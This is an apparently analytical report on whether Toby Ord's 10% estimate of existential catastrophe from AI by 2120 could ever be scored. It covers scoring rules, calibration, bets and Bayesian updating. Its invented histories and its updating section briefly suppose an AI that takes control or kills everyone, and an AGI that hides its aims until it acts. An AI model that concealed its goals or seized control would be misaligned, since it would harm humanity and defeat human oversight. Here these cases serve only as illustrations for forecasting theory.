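Ord's estimate covers the 100 years after the book came out in March 2020, so its window ends in March 2120. People often quote it as a figure for "this century", which ends 20 years earlier, and Ord does too. In the interview, he asked how likely people were to develop something more intelligent than humanity in the next 100 years, and a few sentences later gave a 50% chance "this century". Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its 2022 tournament, listed Ord's figure under 2120 and the tournament's own forecasts under 2100.

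If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance by 2120 would mean about 8% by 2100 (own arithmetic), a difference much smaller than Ord's own margin of error. But the danger is unlikely to be the same every year, because most of it depends on when AGI arrives. A judge who scored the forecast in 2100 would probably miss little if AGI had arrived in the 2060s, but would have marked the forecast wrong before the danger began if AGI arrived in 2105.

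Ord adds that if a catastrophe has delayed effects, he means that the point of no return comes within the 100 years. The estimate would therefore come true if an AI system secured its position in 2119 but did no visible harm until 2150. The judge would have to foresee that harm to score the estimate correctly in March 2120.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Ord's total of one in six allows for the precautions he expects people to take, while his one in three assumes business as usual, without them. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the risk was like Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, where people will probably remove one before pulling the trigger and could remove both if they tried hard enough. He expected them to act partly because the technologies would produce near misses that nobody could ignore.

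Ord wondered whether his business-as-usual figure of one in three should be the headline, since it shows how much people stand to gain by acting. But he found business as usual hard to define. It could mean that efforts to reduce the risk stay at their present level, or that they keep growing at their present rate. He gave no business-as-usual figure for AI alone. If precautions halve the risk from AI as they halve the total, that figure would be about 20% (own arithmetic). It is separate from his 20% estimate of the risk if AGI is built, which already allows for precautions.

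The one-in-three figure assumes that people go on ignoring the dangers, so it can't be scored if they respond. The one in ten has no such condition, but its result may be hard to interpret. If people are still in charge in 2120, Ord's supporters could say that the warnings worked, and sceptics could say that there was never anything to warn about. To decide between them, a historian would have to know what would have happened without the precautions.

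A forecast that prompts people to prevent the event is called self-defeating, and it is difficult to state one correctly. Suppose the risk would be 20% if a forecaster announced no danger, and each percentage point announced leads people to remove one point of risk. Announcing 2% would leave a risk of 18%, and announcing 18% would leave a risk of 2%. Only an announcement of 10% would still be correct after people had heard it (own arithmetic, with invented numbers). No single book is likely to move the risk that much, but Ord acknowledged that estimates raise difficulties of their own when they depend on whether people take one's advice. He still thought, rightly, that a probability normally takes people's responses into account.

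### Five invented histories

The gaps matter more in some futures than in others. Here are five, with the verdict that best fits Ord's wording:

| Invented history | Did the estimate come true? | Could an observer in 2120 settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| An unaligned AI kills everyone in 2070 | Yes | There is no observer |
| AI systems run a stable society in 2110 | Only if people have lost control for good and the future is much worse for it | No |
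| A treaty stops an AI takeover at the last moment | No | Yes, for practical purposes |
| A human dictatorship uses AI to stay in power | Probably not | No |
| Nobody builds AGI | No | Yes, if people are plainly still in charge |

An observer in 2120 could be fairly sure that AI had not caused an existential catastrophe, but could never be certain that it had. Human extinction is the only unambiguous case, and it would leave no observers. Humanity might still recover from any other loss.

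Even if humanity went extinct, people could disagree about whether the estimate had come true. If a cult had told the AI to design a virus, the deaths would count at least partly toward Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. The answer could also depend on what replaces humanity. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of successors to *Homo sapiens*. Greaves argues that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI is intelligent and sentient, or goes on to create large numbers of beings whose lives go well. Ord would presumably still count a massacre by an AI that nobody wanted as a successor, but his definition does not strictly settle the question.

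The hardest case to judge is an AI-run society. An example is a society in 2110 where people are rich and healthy and still hold elections, but AI systems run the companies, courts and armies. Nobody knows whether people could take back control, because nobody has seriously tried. The AI systems say they want what people want, but they would say so whether or not it was true. Ord's statements don't settle whether this would count. He writes that a permanent loss of control could easily be an existential catastrophe, but also that with luck the outcome could be "good or decent", and in the interview he spoke of losing control "in a negative way". A permanent AI guardian might therefore not count if it was kind, but to find out whether it was, an observer would need to know how it would act over the next million years.

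The near miss is much easier to score. Suppose that in 2048 an AI system spreads through the world's data centres, governments shut it down, and a treaty then forbids anyone to build another. People would have good reason to think the danger had been real, but the estimate would not have come true, even in part. The treaty would complicate the scoring only if it ended technological progress for ever, because it could then be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, though not one caused by unaligned AI. Nobody in 2120 could know that the treaty was permanent, since later governments can repeal treaties.

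In the dictatorship, the AI does exactly what its rulers ask. Most people want something else, so the AI is unaligned in a loose sense, but its goals match its operators' goals, so the case probably belongs among Ord's other risks. The regime's permanence is just as uncertain. Suppose it had only a 1% chance of falling and fell anyway in 2300. If a catastrophe requires an actual loss of most of the future's value, none occurred. Under the expected-value definition, one occurred in the year of the takeover, and an equally large piece of good fortune later reversed it. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call such good fortune an "existential eucatastrophe".

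If nobody builds AGI by 2120, a future Ord gave about an even chance, the estimate counts as not having come true. The judge would not have to decide whether some late system surpassed people in "almost every" domain, as long as people were plainly running their own affairs. If people had gradually handed those affairs to weaker systems, the judge would face the same questions as in the AI-run society. Ord's other guess, a 20% risk if people do build AGI, would remain untested.

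## Why a scoring rule cannot grade a single probability

Suppose that in March 2120 people are plainly running their own affairs, and nobody disputes that AI caused no existential catastrophe. A judge grading Ord's 10% would usually use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The judge could calculate a score for Ord's forecast, but would learn almost nothing from it about how good his estimate was.

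### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the best-known rule because forecasters were gaming the old ones. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a forecaster often found it easier to analyse the marking scheme than the weather. He wanted a scheme that gave nobody a reason to forecast anything except what they believed. For a yes/no event, his score is the squared gap between the forecast *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

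Brier score = (p − outcome)²

The score is a penalty, so lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one. (Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability they gave to what happened. A 70% forecast of rain gets a penalty of 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. Gneiting and Raftery trace this rule to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), the report version of their 2007 journal article.

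The two rules differ most at the extremes. Someone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but later successes can lower their average. The logarithmic penalty is infinite, so no later success can make up for it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic rules for this subject, partly for that reason and partly because they are more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

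Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose the chance of the event is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*. With probability *q* the penalty is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p², so:

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster cannot change. The other term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the best report is *q*. The expected penalty under the logarithmic score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest when *p* equals *q*.

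Many sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square. Someone who believes 10% and reports *p* then expects a penalty of 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p, or 0.1 + 0.8p, and minimizes it by reporting zero (own arithmetic). Gneiting and Raftery warn against a similar linear score, which they call improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

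In 1971 the American statistician Leonard Savage worked out what all proper scoring rules have in common, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of his result. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes Savage's paper as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. If we change the sign of the penalties so that they become rewards, we can plot an honest forecaster's expected reward against the probability q that they believe. For the Brier score this gives the curve −q(1 − q), which bends upwards and is lowest in the middle. The expected reward for a fixed report is a straight line that touches the curve where the belief matches the report and lies below it everywhere else, so honesty always does at least as well. Any other curve that bends upwards in this way also yields a proper rule, so there are infinitely many proper rules.

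The argument concerns only incentives before the outcome is known. It shows that forecasters should report the probability they believe, whether that is 10% or a foolish 50%. It doesn't show that a good score afterwards means the belief was well founded.

### Three forecasts for one century

Take three people who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 1%, 10% and 50%. Their penalties would be these (own arithmetic):

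| Forecast | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Logarithmic, no catastrophe | Logarithmic, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If there is no catastrophe, the sceptic at 1% scores better than Ord. That would happen nine times out of ten even if Ord was exactly right and the chance really was 10%. Ord's penalty would be higher than the sceptic's by 0.0099 in each of those nine cases and lower by 0.17 in the tenth, so his average penalty would be lower by 0.0081 (own arithmetic). The proof of propriety concerns that average difference, which nobody will ever observe because the century happens only once.

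Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule would not help. Under such a rule, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery show that, for yes/no events, every rule of this kind gives higher forecasts lower scores when the event doesn't happen. If the century passes without a catastrophe, all these rules would therefore rank the three people in the same order, and anyone who had said 0% would come first.

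In a contest, a forecaster who believed 10% but mainly wanted to finish ahead of the sceptic should report 0.9%, which would give a 90% chance of winning. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes the same incentive to misreport on real forecasting sites. Metaculus tournaments gave money to the top few places, so entrants had a reason to distort their probabilities to improve their chance of a prize. Good Judgment Open used a scoring rule that was not proper.

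Comparing Ord's score with scores for other subjects would also be misleading. In Brier's example, ten real rain forecasts average 0.095 on the halved scale. Ord's score of 0.01 after a century without an existential catastrophe would look nearly ten times as good, but only because rain is common and existential catastrophe is not. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

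### How many centuries a verdict would need

A century without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the sceptic over Ord. The chance of no catastrophe is 99% if the sceptic is right and 90% if Ord is right, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. By Bayes' rule, a reader who began with even odds between the two would end up 52% confident in the sceptic.

That reader would need about 32 independent quiet centuries in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, since 1.1^32 is about 21. The chance of 32 quiet centuries would be about 3% if the risk in each were 10%, and about 72% if it were 1% (own arithmetic).

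If Ord is right, it would take even longer for scores to show it. His average advantage is 0.0081 per event, but chance makes the gap on a single event vary with a standard deviation of 0.054. The standard error of the average gap is 0.054 divided by the square root of the number of events, so it takes about 178 independent events for the expected gap to exceed two standard errors. The logarithmic score is more sensitive here, as Karger and colleagues say, and lowers the number to about 100 (own arithmetic).

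We will never observe either number of events, because the centuries after the first AGI would hardly be independent repeats of this one. The experiment would need 178 separate civilisations, each at the point humanity had reached in 2020. If Ord were right, about 18 of them would suffer an existential catastrophe from AI.

### Calibration and the choice of a set

Weather forecasters avoid this problem because they make many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained only about half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. He could use these results to advise them to be less confident, but no single forecast would have justified that advice, because a dry day should follow an 80% forecast one time in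 five.

Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, and Ord's estimate has no obvious set to belong to. The other rows of his table are the natural candidates, but they are all forecasts of existential catastrophe. If every figure in the table is right and the risks are independent, there is about an 82% chance that none of the eleven catastrophes will happen. If every figure is ten times too high, the chance is about 98% (own arithmetic). In both cases, the most likely result is a century in which none of them happens.

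Collecting the same forecast from many people does not help either. If a thousand researchers each give AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, all their forecasts are about one outcome, so the share of forecasts followed by a catastrophe will be either 0% or 100%.

A judge could instead look at Ord's forecasts on other subjects. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) doubt that this would reveal much. People may be well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test score by the end of a given year, but badly calibrated on long, vague ones. Sarma and colleagues also see no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more.

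The remaining possibility is to judge Ord's estimate alongside other people's forecasts about similar things, but the judge can get almost any answer by choosing which set to use. Among all historical predictions of the end of the world, Ord's looks like another failure. A set of cases where one kind of creature met another with much greater mental abilities would be far less comforting. Each set shares something with the AI case and leaves out something important, and a judge who picks the set after 2120 will know whose view each choice favors.

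Scoring a set of forecasts together can even make a bad one look good. Suppose Ord had also given a 10% chance of landing on seven to each of 99 rolls of a ten-sided die. About ten of the rolls would land on seven, so his 10% forecasts as a whole would be well calibrated whether the risk from AI was 10% or one in a million.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. In Brier's example, this constant forecast would have averaged a penalty of 0.21, more than twice that of the real forecasters, who could tell wet days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery call this ability sharpness. A good forecaster gives probabilities as close to 0% or 100% as possible while staying calibrated. Ord's 10% can't show this skill, because there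 is no second century to which he could have given a different probability.

### When nobody survives to keep score

The scoring described so far requires a judge to be present after either outcome, but extinction would leave nobody to penalize a forecaster for rating it too low. For a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected Brier penalty is then just (1 − q)p². The best report is zero whatever the forecaster believes, so the rule is no longer proper. No other formula can fix this, because a forecaster who is scored only after survival would get the same score for a given report whether they believe 1% or 90%, and so has the same best report in both cases (own derivation).

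Metaculus runs a question of this kind, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which closes on 2 January 2100. By October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters had put the chance at 1%. One user pointed out, half joking, that the best strategy was to give the lowest probability allowed, since nobody would care about the points if humanity died out. A reader replying to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted this as a reason to distrust such forecasts.

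Another reader thought the incentive was far too small to matter, because by 2100 the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, the site closed or the points worthless. Someone then estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist, a 1% chance that the user will still be alive and a 15% chance that the user will care, which multiply to roughly one in 10,000. This is a good reply to the charge that people are lying to win points, but it also means that the score gives them almost no reason to be accurate. Any honesty in the forecasts must come from other motives, such as curiosity or concern for other people.

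Many of the outcomes Ord has in mind would leave people alive, so someone may still be there to score the forecast after some catastrophes. If forecasts were scored after half of all catastrophes, a forecaster would score best on average by reporting half the odds they believe. Someone who believes 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should then report odds of 1 to 18, which is 5.3% (own arithmetic).

The same calculation applies to a proposal that would push forecasts in the opposite direction. Karger and colleagues report that some scholars want scoring rules for existential risk to punish underestimates more than overestimates, because underestimates are much more dangerous. If a judge multiplied the penalty after a catastrophe by ten, a forecaster who believed 10% should report odds of 10 to 9, or 53%. Readers could correct for this if they knew the multiplier and trusted every forecaster to have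 responded to it exactly, which seems a lot to ask. Karger and colleagues prefer to reward honest forecasts and let policymakers weigh the greater harm of underestimating the risk when they decide what to do. That seems right, because people who disagree about how much weight to give that harm can still use the same forecast.

One proposal for questions that nobody can settle in time is to score forecasters on how well they predict the answers of other skilled forecasters. A judge can calculate this score within days, but it measures agreement among forecasters rather than the danger itself.

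### The Yudkowsky–Caplan bet

An ordinary bet on the end of the world is a poor way to make people stand behind their numbers. It has the same flaw as the score, since a pessimist who wins can't collect. In January 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. Caplan (2017) published the terms on the blog EconLog. He gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

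The bet's terms are stricter than Ord's definition. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, even if AI rules the world and keeps them alive. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AGI to end the world. If everyone still seems to be walking around and no AGI is known to have done anything, the world counts as not having ended, even if an AGI might be deceiving them all. These rules avoid nearly all the disputes that a judge of Ord's estimate would face, but they also make the event Yudkowsky and Caplan bet on much narrower.

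The stakes of Caplan's bet give at most a minimum for the probability held by someone who accepts it. Someone who discounts future money at 2% a year after inflation, and who could only take the bet or leave it, would expect to gain on average from taking Caplan's money if they put the chance of the world ending by 2030 above 35%. At a discount rate of zero, the threshold would be 50% (own arithmetic). At either rate, a person at 60% and a person at 99% would both accept.

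But the economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either. Doubling $100 over 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan called the deal mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. If Yudkowsky could borrow at a lower rate elsewhere, he would have done better with a bank loan, however likely he thought the catastrophe was. Otherwise, Caplan was offering cheap credit, which someone with no fear of AI might also have taken.

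Yudkowsky gave a different reason for the bet in the comments. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan's record on the side of the world's survival. He said the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about 2030, but admitted that people might infer something from his thinking that survival until then was the most he could reasonably ask for.

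Caplan has since repeated the bet on terms that are harder to explain as a loan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), he reports paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still there on the same date in 2030. Doubling the money in under four years implies an interest rate of at least 19% a year after inflation (own arithmetic). Few people borrow at that rate unless they are desperate or doubt they will have to repay, so Colburn's acceptance is better evidence of sincere pessimism than Yudkowsky's was. He may still have accepted partly to draw attention to the danger. Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist about AI who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 95%,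 but it has little force against Ord, who thinks there is a 90% chance that he would have to repay.

The terms of a bet on a forecast like Ord's would depend far more on interest than on the chance of catastrophe. At 2% a year above inflation, £100 lent in 2020 grows to about £724 by 2120. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will be able to repay, the lender should ask for about £805. Raising the interest rate from 2% to 2.11% increases the repayment by about the same amount (own arithmetic). Nobody could tell from the terms whether they reflected a 10% chance of catastrophe or a small disagreement about interest rates.

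Paying part of the reward in advance can, in theory, restore the incentive for honesty that is lost when a catastrophe leaves no one to score the forecast. Suppose a forecaster earns £1 minus the Brier penalty. A 10% forecast then earns 19p if there is a catastrophe and 99p if there is not. A sponsor can pay the 19p now and add 80p in 2120 if people are still in charge. Someone who believes 10% expects 91p from reporting it, but only 90p from reporting 0% and collecting £1 at the end, so the honest report has the higher expected payment (own arithmetic, ignoring interest). The forecaster's descendants would have to collect the 80p. The sponsor would also get only an honest report, and would be no better able in 2120 to judge whether 10% had been a good estimate.

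### Whether the catastrophe has a true probability

The proof above used *q* for the chance of the event, which assumes that such a number exists. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a one-off event has a chance. Conor Mayo-Wilson's lecture slides *Three Paths to Subjective Probability* (2013) list the main views of what a probability is: a relative frequency, a tendency of the world to produce an outcome, the degree to which some statements support a conclusion, or the strength of a person's belief.

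On the frequency view, this century has a probability only as a member of some class of centuries or civilisations, and choosing that class raises the same problem as calibration. If probabilities are tendencies, the world of March 2020 may really have had a 10% tendency towards catastrophe, and Ord's estimate may in fact have matched it, but no single outcome could show that it did.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote that "probability does not exist," meaning that it exists only as somebody's degree of belief, so a forecast has no true probability to match. He still thought people should compare their forecasts with what happened, and he used the same squared penalty as Brier to show that a person's probabilities should be consistent with one another. On this view *q* is what the forecaster believes, and the proof of propriety needs nothing more. But the view also implies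 that if Ord's 10% and a sceptic's 1% are both sincere and consistent with the rest of what each believes, neither of them has made a mistake.

De Finetti also held that probabilities apply only to events that somebody could in principle observe. That would rule out part of Ord's estimate, since nobody in 2120 could observe whether a comfortable society run by AI systems had permanently lost its potential.

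Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that anyone who accepts Savage's axioms must treat all uncertainties like ordinary probabilities, so the re-election of Donald Trump has a probability in the same sense as a fair coin toss. This is a good answer to people who say it is meaningless to put a number on an event that can happen only once, but it gives them no way to check the number.

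Ord defines his probability as the credence that humanity *should* have given the evidence, which is closest to the view that probability measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. A face-down playing card is either the ace of spades or not, with no chance involved any longer, but one in 52 is still the right credence for someone who hasn't looked. Turning the card over would not show that this credence was wrong. Similarly, 10% could have been the right reading of the evidence in 2020 whether or not AI causes a catastrophe. But while everyone agrees how many cards are in a pack, there is no such agreement about the evidence on AI. To show that Ord should have said 1%, a critic would have to go back to his evidence and find the mistake there.

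### What a single score can separate

An obvious objection is that if a thousand scores carry information, one score must carry some. Ord's forecast will get a score from a respectable formula, and a lower penalty is better than a higher one.

A single outcome carries some information, but scoring forecasts against it doesn't reliably tell good forecasters from bad. Suppose two people watch a third spin the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers. The first puts the chance of a shot at one in six. The second has never seen a gun, thinks it is an ornament, and says zero. The third person pulls the trigger and the gun doesn't fire. The second onlooker gets a perfect Brier score and the first gets a penalty of 0.03, and both scores are correct. Anyone who used a single score like this to decide which of the two to consult about firearms would choose the wrong one five times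 out of six.

How much evidence one outcome provides depends on which forecasters are being compared. The next table compares Ord's 10% with some rival estimates of the same event. Each entry shows which estimate the outcome would favour and the likelihood ratio (own arithmetic).

| Rival estimate | No catastrophe by 2120 | Catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Rival, 1.11 | Ord, 200 |
| 1% | Rival, 1.10 | Ord, 10 |
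| 50% | Ord, 1.8 | Rival, 5 |
| 90% | Ord, 9 | Rival, 9 |
| 99% | Ord, 90 | Rival, 9.9 |

A century without catastrophe would be strong evidence against anyone who had been 99% sure of one, and moderate evidence against someone at 90%. Ord would deserve some credit for having been less pessimistic. But it would barely distinguish him from the sceptics. Ord gave a 90% chance of no catastrophe, so the evidence would favour even someone who had called catastrophe impossible over him by a ratio of only 1.11, the maximum for any lower estimate.

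An actual catastrophe would be much stronger evidence about the sceptics' estimates. It would favour Ord's estimate over James Fodor's one in 2,000 by a ratio of 200, enough to change most people's minds if anyone survived. But it would not show that 10% was right, because the same event would favour an estimate of 50% over Ord's by a ratio of five.

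## What years without a catastrophe show

By December 2026, nearly seven of the hundred years in Ord's forecast had passed without an existential catastrophe, as far as anyone can tell. The estimate for the remaining years should therefore be a little lower, unless other evidence has raised it. How much lower depends on how much of the risk he assigned to the years that have passed.

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If Ord's 10% is spread over the century at a constant rate *h*, then:

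(1 − h)^100 = 0.9

This makes *h* about 0.105% a year. In December 2026 the window had 93 years and three months left, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time was about 9.4%. If there is no catastrophe before March 2100, the chance for the last 20 years will be about 2% (own arithmetic). The years without a catastrophe have so far lowered the estimate by about 0.6 of a percentage point, which is small given that Ord thought it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

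Each year without a catastrophe is stronger evidence against forecasts that expect one sooner. A commenter on the post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers someone who gives doom a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, and no chance after that. If no catastrophe happens, this person's estimate falls by an average of only about 0.1 percentage points a week, but it reaches zero by the end of the ten years.

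### Fixed and rolling windows

The 9.4% answers a fixed question, whether the catastrophe comes before March 2120. People more often talk about "the next hundred years", and when they say it again a year later, the end date has moved by a year. Under a constant hazard rate the two questions soon have very different answers (own arithmetic):

| Date, if all is quiet until then | Chance by March 2120 | Chance in the next hundred years |
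|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 10% | 10% |
| December 2026 | 9.4% | 10% |
| March 2070 | 5.1% | 10% |
| March 2100 | 2.1% | 10% |
| March 2119 | 0.1% | 10% |

Someone who said 10% in 2020 and says 10% today has either kept the same view or become slightly more worried, depending on which question they are answering. This is easy to miss when comparing quotations from different years.

A 10% risk in every century would also be a gloomy forecast. Ord described to Wiblin and colleagues a simple model in which the risk per century stays the same for ever. Humanity's average remaining lifespan is then one divided by the risk, which is 100 centuries at 1% and two centuries at 50%. At 10% it would be ten centuries, and the chance of a catastrophe within that time would be 65% (own arithmetic). Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people overrate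 the value of reducing existential risk partly because they look at cumulative figures like the 65% instead of the risk in each period. Ord himself doesn't expect a constant rate, because he thinks people may well bring the risks down.

### Danger that begins with AGI

A constant hazard rate is the wrong model for AI, because nearly all of the risk should come after AGI is developed. It suits asteroid impacts, which are about equally likely in any century.

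Suppose that Ord's 50% chance of AGI is spread evenly over the century, that AGI would carry his 20% risk of catastrophe, and that any catastrophe would come soon after AGI arrives. As long as there is no AGI, the chance of a catastrophe by March 2120 falls from 10% to 9.7% in December 2026, 6.7% in 2070 and 3.3% in 2100 (own arithmetic). It falls only because AGI has less time left to arrive. The risk if AGI does arrive stays at 20%, because years without AGI give no evidence about it.

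Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, uses an example from Katja Grace. You plan to start a long drive at three o'clock, but there is a 10% chance that the trip will be cancelled. As three o'clock approaches and the trip is still on, your chance of having a car accident today goes up. Once you are driving, it goes down with each mile you drive safely. You weren't on the road that morning, so not having an accident then is no evidence of how dangerous the road is.

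If AGI arrives, Ord's estimate should rise to 20%, and each year without a catastrophe should then lower it. If the risk is spread evenly over the first 20 years of AGI, the estimate would fall to 11% after ten years without a catastrophe and to about 1% after nineteen (this report's calculation).

That assumes a dangerous AGI would show itself. If it hides its aims at first, as Ord expects, the first quiet years are almost as likely with a dangerous AGI as with a harmless one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Carlsmith agrees that things may look fine until a catastrophe begins. But he recalls someone who would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", and he objects to this kind of reasoning. He is right, because if signs of trouble would raise an estimate, their absence has to lower it, at least slightly.

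How far even a full century of exposure should move someone depends on what they thought the possibilities were. Take a person split evenly between two views, that AI carries a 20% risk over the century and that it carries none. Overall, this person is at 10%, like Ord. After a century without a catastrophe, their credence in the risky view is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

A century without a catastrophe would lower a 50% credence in the risky view to 44%. Lowering it below 5% would take fourteen such centuries (own arithmetic).

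We learn more from survival when the range includes a very high risk, as in the earlier example of four equally likely conditional risks, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 69%. If humanity came through the arrival of AGI without a catastrophe, someone with that range would lower their credence in the 69% view from 25% to about 10%. If humanity then faced the same risk again, that person's estimate for the second round would be 10% instead of 20% (own arithmetic). Ord's estimate is an average over a broad range, so it should behave more like the one in this example.

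### Predictable changes of mind

These falling figures may look like a mistake, because if Ord can foresee that his estimate will be lower in 2070, it seems he should lower it now.

On a fixed question, a coherent forecaster's expected future credence equals their present credence. "Expected" means the average of the credences they might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average differed from their present credence, they would already know something that their present credence left out. They can still often predict which way their credence will move next. Under the constant hazard rate, someone at 10% can be 99.9% sure of being at about 9.9% a year later. There is a 0.1% chance that the catastrophe happens and their credence rises to 100%, which offsets the likely small decline when the two outcomes are averaged (own arithmetic).

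You can also predict that your estimate of a risk will probably rise. In another of Grace's examples, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. After a mile, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall ahead. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive.

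Under the rule, nobody should give more than a 50% chance that their credence will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Ord's two guesses are exactly at the limit, since they imply a 50% chance that AGI comes and his 10% rises to 20%, and a 50% chance that it doesn't and the 10% falls to zero. A sceptic at 1% should be at least 90% sure of never reaching Ord's figure. If the sceptic sees about an even chance that the AI systems of the 2030s will raise their estimate that far, 1% is too low today.

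Carlsmith failed this test himself. Alongside the 5% estimate in his 2021 report, he gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by 2070. Together these figures implied that, once he saw machines more capable than people, he would be 92% sure that humanity would avoid catastrophe. He soon realised that he wouldn't be that confident. He then raised his estimate to more than 10%, a change that should have been less likely than not if his earlier figure was right. He writes that perhaps he had seen worrying evidence in the meantime, or perhaps he "was just wrong". People often revise their estimates for the second reason, so a change isn't always a sign of new evidence.

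### Two thousand centuries of natural risk

Ord's book does draw a strong conclusion from survival, but only about natural hazards. He had worked out the mathematics the year before with two colleagues. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that extinction has a constant rate μ per year, so the chance of surviving *t* years is:

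P(survival) = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction from natural hazards were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving would be one in ten, so the rate is probably below that too. Counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers this probable limit to one in 870,000. Per century, the three limits are roughly 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01% (own arithmetic). They cover all natural hazards combined, including any that nobody has thought of.

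### The anthropic shadow

A well-known objection to treating years without a catastrophe as evidence of safety is that nobody can discover that their own species died out long ago. If people lived on a thousand planets and were wiped out on 990 of them, the people on the other ten would all see no extinction in their past and might conclude that they were safe.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this effect and gave a simple model of it. In their example, an eruption like Toba's in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago has a 50% chance of happening over some period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories have no eruption, and another 5% have one that people survive, so only one in eleven surviving histories contains an eruption. Observers who relied on their own past would estimate the chance of an eruption at 9% instead of 50%,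 too low by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events, and for events that nobody could survive, they say we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

Turchin (2022) takes the idea further in *A Pin and a Balloon*, arguing that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and that a surprisingly small human action could set it off. The post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the same reasoning to failed predictions of doom, with an added note that the argument may be "too clever". If the objection is sound, it also applies to AI, because people living through quiet years after AGI could learn nothing from them about extinction.

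Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limits against this worry. If intelligent observers can sometimes appear early, most survivors in a very dangerous world will have appeared early and will see a short past, so a long past is still good evidence of safety. In their basic model, the limits change by less than a factor of two. The evidence disappears only if observers need nearly 200,000 years to develop and can hardly ever do it faster. They find that implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

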